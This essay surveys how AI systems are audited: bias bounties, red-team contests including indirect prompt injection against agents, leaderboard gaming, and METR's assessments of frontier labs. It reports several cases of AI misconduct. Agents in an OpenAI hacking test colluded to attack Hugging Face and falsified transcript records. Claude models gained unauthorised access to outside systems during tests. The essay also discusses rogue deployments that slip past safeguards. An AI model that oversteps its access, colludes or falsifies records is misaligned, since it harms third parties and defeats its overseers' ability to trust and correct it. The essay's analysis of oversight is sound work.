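|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Money for each valid flaw that nobody has reported before | Flaws that are quick to find and clearly within the rules |
| Contest | Prizes and a place in the ranking | As many successes as possible against the set targets |
| User report | Nothing, except perhaps a fix | Whatever annoyed or hurt them |
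| Data donation | Nothing | Records of ordinary use, whether or not anything went wrong |

### What happens to a report

Suppose a customer finds that the bank's app sometimes shows her another customer's statement. She sends the bank's bounty programme the steps that led to the fault, the app's version number and a screenshot.

Someone then triages the report, which means following the steps in it to see whether the fault recurs, checking that the programme's rules cover it, rating how serious it is and comparing it with earlier reports. Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a customer who found the same one a day later would get nothing. If the report is valid and new, the bank's engineers fix the app and someone tries the steps again.

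The core of coordinated disclosure is reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later. Companies normally pay a bounty only if the researcher keeps the flaw secret until it is fixed, as Kayser-Bril notes in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. This gives the company a good deal of control. A bank, for example, can leave its loan model out of the programme, call a serious flaw minor to save money, or delay the repair while the customer who reported it has to stay silent. Many security researchers therefore set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if the company hasn't fixed the flaw.

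### Twitter's bounty for bias

In September 2020 a Twitter user showed that the site's image-cropping algorithm kept cutting Barack Obama out of a picture of him and a white politician. Twitter's own tests confirmed that the algorithm treated people unequally, and in May 2021 the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped. That summer it asked outsiders to look for other problems with the algorithm.

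Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and gave entrants access to the model and the cropping code. It worked more like a contest than a bounty. Over 30 individuals and teams entered, and five winners shared $7,000.

Twitter's staff found the scoring rules the hardest part to design. The rules had to be concrete enough for four judges to compare entries, yet broad enough to cover harms nobody at Twitter had thought of. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winner showed that the model favoured faces that were slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine. The runner-up found that it rarely picked out people with white hair, and the third-placed entry showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Several entrants found similar harms independently.

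A member of Twitter's ethics team said it would have taken the team a year to identify all these biases. Kayser-Bril replies that $7,000 was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and that some 25 entrants worked unpaid. He puts the average reward for a security flaw at over $10,000. Companies pay that much because security helps them sell and because the law requires them to disclose data breaches. They have less reason to pay for reports of bias, which often harms people who aren't their paying customers.

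He also points out that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm, rather than those that order the timeline or match users to advertisements. Twitter was already phasing out automatic cropping, so even a damning entry would have done it little harm. The event is good evidence that outsiders can find bias quickly, but it does little to show that companies will let them examine the most important algorithms.

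### Too many reports

Someone who cares only about money will send a report when its chance of earning a reward, p, times the reward, R, exceeds the cost of writing it, c:

p × R > c

If the reward for a valid bug report is $2,000, submitting reports that each take two days of work worth $800 makes sense only if each has at least a 40% chance of being valid. If an AI model writes a report for ten cents, a 1 in 20,000 chance is enough. The company may still need half an hour to reject each invalid report.

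curl's maintainers ended their bounty at the end of January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they said that the payments had led to abuse. Google warned in March that AI-generated reports to its bounty for open-source software included invented bugs and trivial ones. By October it had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that programme, as Keverenge (2026) describes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that invalid submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers.

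Ending rewards removes the reason to send junk reports, but it also means honest researchers don't get paid. Pausing a programme is worse for security because it closes a route for reporting real flaws. A programme could instead make bad reports expensive, for example by charging a $20 deposit that it refunds if the report is valid. With the $2,000 reward, a sender would then need about a 1% chance of being right to break even, though the deposit might also deter students and researchers in poor countries. Requiring a test that triggers the flaw automatically would be fairer and would save the reviewer most of the half hour.

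Duplicate reports of real flaws had become the Linux kernel team's main complaint by 2026, and neither remedy prevents them. Publishing reports of minor flaws, as curl now does, at least lets people see what others have already found.

### Contests at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other organisations supplied the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, which ranged from getting a model to give false information to making it help with hacking. The winners received a graphics card.

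ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that the chatbots were hard to push into breaking their rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. Ordinary users could therefore mislead a chatbot by accident, perhaps just by sounding sure of something false. An audit limited to deliberate attacks would miss such errors.

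The event produced more than 17,000 conversations, but they can't be used to compare companies. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra filters, and the data did not identify which company's model gave each answer. The time limit also favoured faults that people can find in a few minutes.

The organisers changed the task in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) explains that contestants had to report flaws in a single model, all using the same open-source testing tool. A flaw meant a problem that the model card, a developer's summary of what its model can and can't do, didn't capture. A panel of judges decided which reports qualified, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. This was much closer to an audit than tricking eight chatbots, because the judges could compare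 each report with a written claim.

### Contests on AI agents

Gray Swan runs public contests. In March and April 2025 it offered $171,800 to people who could make AI agents break their rules. It rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being first to break a model, so that both beginners and specialists had something to aim for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. An AI judge ruled on each submission, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

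*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in late 2025 that focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The contest had 41 scenarios and 13 models, and the models' names were hidden so that contestants couldn't target a particular company. To succeed, a contestant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep its final message from revealing this. A program checked the action and a language model graded the message.

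The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants saw the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind. A few skilled contestants also had a disproportionate effect on the results.

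The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, states that Gray Swan held five more rounds between January and August 2026. In Gray Swan's broader contest that November, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts for the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the least resistant. Even a 0.3% rate is a concern when attempts take little effort, because someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

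Companies also help pay for the contests that test their models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored $300,000 in prizes in October 2026. This conflict of interest is less serious than a hired auditor's, because contestants earn more when a sponsor's model does badly. But the organiser has no such incentive, and developers helped design the scenarios in the late 2025 contest, so outsiders should still ask what the scenarios left out.

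The supply of contestants is another weak point. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contest, in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than that, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A low success rate may be partly due to the best attackers not taking part.

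### Estimating how many flaws remain

When two teams search the same program independently, the overlap in their findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Say team A finds 40 flaws and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. B found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If B found 30% of all the flaws too, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

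total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. Because the overlap is so small, the true total could be anywhere from roughly 75 to 145, even if chance is the only source of error.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the program has 150 flaws, of which 50 are easy to find and 100 are hard.

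| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Found by team A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by team B | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

In each of the first two columns, the overlap is A's finds times B's finds, divided by the true number of flaws. The teams' totals and overlap are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100. But 92 flaws remain, more than twice the estimated number remaining, and most of them are hard ones. The estimate can also be far too high if A examines only the login page and B only the payments page, because their finds will hardly overlap.

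A bounty programme could use duplicate reports to estimate how many flaws remain unfound, since a higher share of duplicates suggests that fewer are left. However, if most bounty hunters run the same AI model, they will keep finding the same flaws. Duplicates would rise and the estimate would fall, even if the code were no safer.

The method works even less well for AI models, because nobody has a good way to count their flaws. In the late 2025 agent contest, the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. Two attacks that differed by a comma could count separately, so the 8,648 successes are not all different flaws. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, and attackers were still far from running out of successful attacks when it ended. That may mean there were many more flaws to find, or that contestants kept rewording attacks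 that already worked.

### Complaints and donated data

User complaints can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, as they did with Twitter's image cropping. But a thousand complaints could come from a product that fails often or from one that rarely fails but has a billion users. To estimate how often something goes wrong, researchers also need data from people who didn't complain.

Mozilla collected reports and usage data from volunteers to study YouTube's recommendations. It gave them RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting any video they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets*, 37,380 people in 190 countries installed it, but only 1,662 of them (4.4%) filed a report between July 2020 and May 2021, flagging 3,362 videos in total. The other volunteers still donated data on how much they used YouTube, which Mozilla needed to estimate how common regrets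 were.

YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, according to The Mac Observer's *YouTube Regrets*. How bad this is depends on what share of people's viewing comes from recommendations. If that share were also about 70%, viewers would be no more likely to regret a recommended video than any other.

Pollack Media's *YouTube recommendations serve up most videos viewers wish they'd never seen* reports YouTube's reply that its own surveys found users satisfied with its recommendations, and that it could not properly review Mozilla's definition of "regrettable" or the validity of the data. The complaint about the definition is fair, since each volunteer decided what counted as regrettable. But YouTube could check the result better than anyone, because it had the viewing records of all its users.

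Mozilla later used data from 22,722 people to study whether YouTube's controls let users change what it recommends. Mozilla released the full list of videos recommended to these participants, according to its *RegretsReporter Dataset*. Other researchers can therefore calculate what share of recommendations people rejected. However, the participants chose to install a tool for investigating YouTube, so they may be more critical than most viewers.

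### Voting on which model is better

Chatbot Arena, a website created in 2023, turned user feedback into a ranking of AI models. A visitor typed a question, received answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The site then gave each model a score, much as chess federations rate players. If two models have scores R₁ and R₂, the chance that voters prefer the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

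A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of votes, not counting ties. The formula accounts for each opponent's strength, so a model can't reach the top just by beating weak ones. But the votes measure which answer people liked, and many voters can't tell whether a confident answer is true.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

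Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if no version is better than the others. Suppose all 27 are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, which corresponds to a 53% win rate against an equally good version. This small advantage can move a model up several places when the leading models are close together. If some versions are better, part of the gain is real. The site could remove the part due to luck by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen version on new votes alone.

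Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. The data helps because companies can train on the kinds of questions that voters ask. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company could climb the ranking this way without improving its model for anyone except the site's voters. The site had also dropped 205 models without notice, and its official list of retired models had only 47.

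The researchers called on the ranking's operators to publish every score permanently, set a public limit on private versions, list all removed models, and treat open and closed models equally in how often they appear and how they are removed. They disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

The site's operators disputed several findings. They replied that any company could submit models, that a company submitting more than others was not getting unfair treatment, and that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could try them. This partly answers the charge of favouritism but doesn't address the inflated scores. If every company tested 27 versions and published the best, all the scores would be too high. Companies that could afford only one version would still be at a disadvantage.

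### Disclosing flaws in AI models

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has one maker and one fix. After Freund revealed the xz backdoor, administrators could check whether they had one of the two affected versions and replace it. Disclosure is harder for a researcher who finds a way to make a chatbot misbehave, because the same method may work on several companies' models and may have no single fix.

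A developer can retrain an AI model or add a filter to fix a reported failure, but this may only make the failure rarer. If the model used to fail in 8% of tries and now fails in 0.2%, the researcher has to decide whether that counts as fixed. Publishing the details might help attackers find a new wording that works more often. Retraining can also change other answers, so the developer has to repeat its earlier tests.

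The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped analyse the late 2025 agent contest. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attack worked across models and scenarios, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that worked against the most resistant models were especially likely to work against the others. A researcher who reports an attack only to the company whose model she tested may therefore leave its rivals' customers exposed.

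A researcher who finds a flaw in one model has no single place to report it to everyone else it may affect. She would have to work out which other developers to warn, and then which businesses have built products on their models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

Gray Swan and its partners had to improvise rules for sharing the attacks their contestants found. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American government institutes received all of them. The organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen but not on any of the closed models. These rules protected the companies with closed models better than they protected people running Qwen.

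Under this arrangement, a developer doesn't automatically learn when an attack on a rival's model would also work on its own. The two institutes are well placed to fix this, because they have the full data and the staff to try an attack on other models. They could warn each affected developer privately, under a common deadline. But they would hold a large collection of working attacks, which would be valuable to a thief, and some foreign developers may be reluctant to deal with a British or American agency.

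Whoever coordinates the warnings will need reports that others can reproduce. A report should give the model's version and settings and the number of attempts and failures, since a single screenshot could show a one-in-a-thousand accident. The common testing tool at DEF CON in 2024 was a step toward such reports. After the deadline, the coordinator could rerun the test and publish each model's failure rate before and after the fix, while keeping the attack private.

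## Outside assessment of the leading AI developers

Bounties and contests let thousands of people attack a finished product, but they reveal little about what happens inside the companies that train the most capable models, where staff use AI systems that the public has never seen. A few organisations now examine these companies from within, with their agreement. One is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

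METR is funded mainly by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Some of these employees have donated to AVERI, Brundage's institute. METR does, however, make heavy use of free access to the companies' models. It has run trial assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR, though often called an auditor, had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. An audit compares evidence with agreed criteria, and nobody has agreed on criteria for most of the questions METR studies, such as how likely a model is to act against its developer's wishes.

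Outside assessments of frontier developers take four main forms.

| Form | What the assessor examines | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | A nearly finished model | What the model can do, and how it behaves in the tests | Models that the company uses only in-house |
| Review of a risk report | The company's written argument and some of its evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Facts that the company left out |
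| Assessment of the whole company | Internal models, and information about how staff use and monitor them | Risks from the company's own use of AI | Changes after the assessment |
| Investigation after an incident | Logs, and the people who know the systems | What happened in one case | How often similar things happen |

### Tests before release

Before releasing a model, a developer may give outside evaluators access to test whether the model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon. If they find a dangerous ability, the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release. But the evaluators may have only a week for testing, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently.

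Testing just before release is also late and rather arbitrary. The company's own staff may have used the model for months by then, and some models never reach customers, so a pre-release test would never cover them. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

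Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. METR works mostly on unintended behaviour, so even a perfect METR assessment would leave much of the list to other auditors.

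### AI Assurance Levels

When a company says outsiders have assessed it, the assessment could have involved a week of queries or months of reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to help readers tell the difference. The levels differ in how much the auditor is allowed to see, how long the auditing continues and how much the auditor must rely on the company's claims.

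At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), an auditor studies a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

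The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, move towards continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to mislead the auditor. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might read a description of the monitoring software and test it on some agents the company supplies. At AAL-2, she might also interview the people who handle the alerts and go through their records. At either level, she could still miss a group of agents the company had left off its list. To rule that out, she would need evidence that the company couldn't edit, perhaps a measurement of everything its computers were running.

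A high AAL, like a high Common Criteria level, describes how thorough the check was, and a dangerous company could undergo an AAL-4 audit and fail it. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding about monitoring would lapse if the company gave its agents a new tool that the monitor doesn't cover.

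The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had taken a narrower view in August 2025, treating outside assessment as a supplement to a company's own work on the most severe risks. Outside assessors could confirm an internal result or supply expertise the company lacked. That makes sense for a subject like biological weapons, where a developer may employ few specialists. But if the company decides when it needs help, it is unlikely to seek it on a question it wrongly believes it has settled.

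### Reviewing a company's own risk report

Anthropic writes reports arguing that its models pose little risk, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge whether the redacted passages mattered. It warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

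In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text, and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR was more critical that May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such questions. METR argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it.

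The small sample probably matters more than the miscount, though the miscount is embarrassing. If 15 randomly chosen employees had all answered "no" to a question, up to 18% of all staff might still say "yes", at 95% confidence, by the formula auditors use for clean samples. Counting a missing sixteenth answer as another "no" would lower that only to 17%.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the months since the model's release had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could do such research by itself.

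A review can rest on much less evidence than this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the company's August 2026 report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Reviewers with this little access can find weak arguments, but they cannot find incidents that the company failed to mention.

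### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models produce before answering. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved what it could disclose.

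METR organised its evidence under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the company's safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change considerably within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

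The companies could not veto METR's public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval. But each company could redact or anonymise information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

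Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the trial without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report. Being able to leave may have given the four companies that stayed some influence, since METR had a reason to keep them in the trial.

METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected the design of the trial and how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

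That seems right, and it limits the report's usefulness. A legislator can learn from the report that the risk exists across the industry, but a customer can't use it to judge whether Google or OpenAI controls its agents better.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, around 1,200 AI agents that should have been working separately on OpenAI's hacking tests contacted one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and agreed to an independent investigation eight days later.

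Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the assessment with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They were to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to look at more data, for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the team to seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the hacking test had contributed.

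METR says that under the agreement the team could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The team also could not investigate related events from May onwards and after 13 July, which OpenAI has acknowledged.

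The seventh question was fair, because the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way, which gave agents assigned those targets a reason to cheat. But the agreement let the investigators examine a cause that lay partly outside OpenAI, since other people had designed the test, while keeping them from examining the most obvious cause inside the company, its training of the models.

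For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could show how the attack worked but were a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of it. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the first set, from a simple search for any agent that had used the main communication channel. In total, the team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

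To check that their collection of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts lacked small parts. A sample of 100 can support a claim of about that strength. If the team had traced all 100, it could have said with 95% confidence that less than 3% of the messages were missing.

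The records were not fully reliable, because the agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the team found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

The investigators also couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it. The team could therefore read what the agents had done but couldn't rerun them with different instructions, which is how researchers normally test an explanation of a model's behaviour.

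Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all. The team had six days, so it gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

These analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made many mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expects that the report still contains others.

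More seriously, GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. The team saw no sign that its analysts were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another company might have been safer, at least for checking a sample of the work, but OpenAI might well have refused because the transcripts contained its trade secrets.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it values at about $400,000. OpenAI eventually let the team use the models at ten times the original speed. The free access was not income for METR, so it is a weaker conflict of interest than a fee, but it meant that OpenAI decided how much analysis the investigators could do in the time they had.

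OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR stated that the public version left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions it had pointed out. In response to OpenAI's comments, METR corrected factual errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

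Critics complained that three people were far too few, that the questions were too narrow, and that a company with this much control over the text could not call the result independent. They also pointed out that OpenAI could punish an unwelcome report by keeping METR out of the next investigation. Some wanted investigators with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's permission.

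METR knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and it admits that this influenced judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its claims and conclusions. It also credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing more data than the company had first agreed to. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary that shares the report's title, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

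METR's admission shows that the hope of future access can sway an assessor much as fees can. V in the inequality for auditors' incentives would then be the value of the next invitation. However, it would be hard to soften the number of agents involved without lying, and METR published several findings that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. Readers have more reason to be wary of the report's tone and omissions.

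The critics' complaint about scope is harder to answer, because however open OpenAI was during the visits, there were questions the team wasn't allowed to ask. The return visits do count in the company's favour, since it could have stopped after two days, when the investigators had less than a quarter of the transcripts they ended up with.

### The incident Anthropic missed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests.

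Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case that September. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. Testing for dangerous abilities can therefore be dangerous itself, so an assessor should also ask how well the environment is sealed.

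Anthropic found the fourth incident almost by accident. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, but they missed a set that staff came across in August while preparing transcripts for METR. The outside investigators thus helped uncover an incident before they had read anything, because Anthropic had to collect the evidence for them.

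The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewer was again a model from the family under suspicion, and the first scan would have missed any incident without the usual signs of internet access.

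An outside check of these transcripts would be valuable for that reason. METR does not appear to have published any results from them yet.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed replacing occasional visits by outside evaluators with a permanent presence. Under the main terms, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), every frontier company would give a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its rivals. Its commitment includes the evaluators' right to publish and its own right to redact sensitive material.

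Anthropic is paying for independent evaluation, starting with the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company itself said pooled or government funding would be better. One client's fee hardly matters to a firm of Accenture's size, but it may matter a good deal to the employees who manage that client's account.

METR followed in October with a team that has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Another outside evaluator, SecureBio, is also involved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned in the article that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests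 as well as access.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of these terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build their successors might soon progress faster than anyone can check. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

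METR was allowed to reveal that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions because readers know roughly what they are missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. That is a loss here because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it.

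*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what an outsider with access can add. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate of a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

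The public statement was literally true if the factor was 1.97. But the gap between 1.97 and two is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and a reader would naturally have assumed a factor well below two. Only someone who had seen the private figure could have pointed this out.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. This is good evidence that evaluators embedded at Anthropic can publish an unwelcome judgement, at least once and early in the arrangement.

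SE Gyges argues that METR can't act as a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

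The point about authority seems the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to change its practices. METR can only inform the public, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Doing so just after a critical report would hurt Anthropic's reputation, which gives METR some protection but not the power of a regulator. The staffing problem may ease if other evaluators join, and social ties are easier to tolerate when others can check the team's findings.

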